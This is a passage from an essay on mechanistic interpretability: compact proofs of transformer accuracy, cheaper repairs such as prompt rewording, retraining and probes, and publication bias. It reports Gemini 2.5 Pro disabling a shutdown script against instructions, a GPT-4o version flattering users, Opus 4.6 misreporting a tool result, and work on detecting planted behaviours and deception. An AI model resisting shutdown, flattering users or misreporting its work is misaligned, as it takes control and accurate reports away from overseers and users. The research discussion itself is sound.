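A proof can account for the unexplained parts of a model by assuming they do as much harm as possible. Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 4.0. If the unexplained parts can never reduce that lead by more than 1.5, the model is guaranteed to give the right answer. But if they could reduce it by 6.0, the proof fails, even though they may normally have almost no effect.

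In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward block. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, then copies the number it attends to.

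The models have 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the team could measure their accuracy exactly by trying all of them. The team then used its explanation to write much shorter proofs that accuracy was at least a certain value.

| Method of proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Split the model into three paths and check each | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
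| Also use the explanation to avoid checking many cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| A similar shortcut with a cruder approximation | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because they rely on pessimistic assumptions about whatever they leave unchecked.

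A proof that examines the parts of a model separately can guarantee much less than the model achieves, because it has to assume the worst case for every part at once. Suppose that one part contributes 5 to the right answer on some inputs and 1 on the rest, while another contributes 1 on the first group of inputs and 5 on the others. Together they always contribute 6, but the proof can guarantee only 2, the sum of their minimums. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of their model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting bound was useless. They expect this to be a major obstacle in larger models, where small errors would pass through many layers.

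The shorter proofs are still useful for evaluating explanations. Among proofs of the same length, the proven accuracy tended to be higher when the model matched the team's simplified account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. In a talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross proposes them as a way to trust explanations produced by an AI system. A checker could verify the proof, so no one would have to trust the system that wrote it.

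Even a successful proof of this kind might not satisfy the bank. These proofs concern average accuracy, and a bound of 95.31% allows failures on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Those failures could include an attacker's phrase. To prove that a fault is absent, researchers would need a bound that covers every relevant input and a precise definition of the fault. The fault is easy to define when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a comparable definition of deceiving a user.

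Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of how the unexplained parts of a model typically behave. Such estimates might produce useful results for larger models, but they would not provide the certainty that distinguishes a proof from a test. They would be least reliable for a deliberately hidden fault, because such a fault is not typical.

### Cheaper ways to the same repair

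A diagnosis without a guarantee has to compete with simpler methods that also lack one. The earlier essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes the sweeping claim that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it.

DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and requesting the next one would shut down the computer. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers first read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they didn't examine its activations.

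Rewording the prompt was an easy and effective fix, but its success is weaker evidence of confusion than the team suggests. A model with a mild preference for continuing might also comply with a firmer instruction. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by removing the conflict without mentioning priority, for example by letting the model finish the problems before the shutdown. If it still disabled the script, confusion about the task would be a poor explanation.

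Further training can also remove a fault without a diagnosis of the model's internals, as it did after OpenAI trained GPT-4o on insecure code. Potts describes a naturally occurring case, in which a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering to users. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and system prompt, without identifying a circuit. But Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that better tools might have helped expert testers, who had felt before the release that something was off, trace that impression to a cause. This is plausible but untested, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

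Searching the training data would have been a good alternative to an attribution graph for the geometry problem on which Claude Opus 4.6 switched between the answers 24 and 48. A developer could list the problems where the model's calculations often give a different answer from the label, then check those labels by hand. This would find this problem's wrong label and others. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the data.

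Simple probes are another strong competitor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls them a boring technique that actually works. His team had expected probes built from sparse-autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. Still, he would be shocked if ordinary probes could detect deception with more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in a new generation of models.

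The following table sets out four direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026.

| Task | Methods compared | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests | Autoencoder features, or a direction from one pair of prompts | Autoencoders did not beat the single direction |
| Detect harmful intent in users' requests | Autoencoders, or a simple baseline | Baseline |
| Find planted behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B | Internal tools, or many varied prompts | Varied prompts |
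| Reduce hiring bias in realistic prompts | Instructions alone, or instructions and an edit to activations | Instructions and the edit |

Autoencoders did not perform best in any of these four comparisons, but the hiring edit shows that changing a model's internals can achieve something that instructions alone do not. None of the four compares a traced circuit with rewording the prompt or further training on the same natural error. That comparison would best show whether circuit diagnoses are worth the effort.

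An explanation can also be useful in ways that comparing repairs would not show. The DeepMind team still recommends autoencoders for finding things that nobody thought to look for, and building a dataset when the target is already clear. The indirect-object circuit led researchers to test sentences that repeat both names. When Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result, the user could not tell from the false number whether the model meant to mislead or had repeated its own calculation. In the discussion of Nanda's essay, a reader argued that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, only information from inside the models could distinguish them.

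If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become inadequate as models are used in more adversarial settings.

### Unpublished failures

Published cases probably make circuit diagnosis look more reliable than it is. Suppose that researchers investigate 100 errors and find the right explanation for 20. Suppose also that a repair works 90% of the time when the explanation is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The working repairs would then number

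20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.3 = 18 + 24 = 42

If researchers publish only these, a reader sees 42 successes and no failures, even though the method explained a fifth of the errors and more than half of the published explanations are wrong.

Trying many interventions on one error has a similar effect. If an irrelevant feature has a 10% chance of correcting the answer, a team that tries ten such features has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.9¹⁰, assuming independence). Testing the chosen feature on new errors would expose most of these accidental successes, but readers still wouldn't know about the errors for which the team found nothing.

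Publications often leave out the numbers needed to correct for this. Zhao and colleagues, for example, didn't report how many calculations they had tried to repair, and developers choose which of their own models' faults to write about. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly complain that, for image models, pictures of what a neuron responds to are often strange and abstract unless someone has picked out the clear ones.

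Gao points out that incentives make the problem worse. Researchers who adopt a stricter test will usually get less impressive results than earlier papers did, so they have little reason to adopt one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the DeepMind team, warns that if researchers judge every project by whether it beats a simple method, the projects that survive will be those that improved a score, whether or not they helped anyone understand a model.

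Researchers do sometimes publish failures. The DeepMind team published its disappointing results with autoencoders, and both Sandoval and Yuan's team reported repairs that failed. But a few published failures can't show how many others went unpublished.

A team could estimate the true success rate by choosing errors at random before tracing any of them. If 20 of 50 such errors led to repairs that also worked on new prompts, the success rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 28% and 54%. The team could also try further training and a reworded prompt on the same 50 errors to see how many of those repairs needed a circuit.
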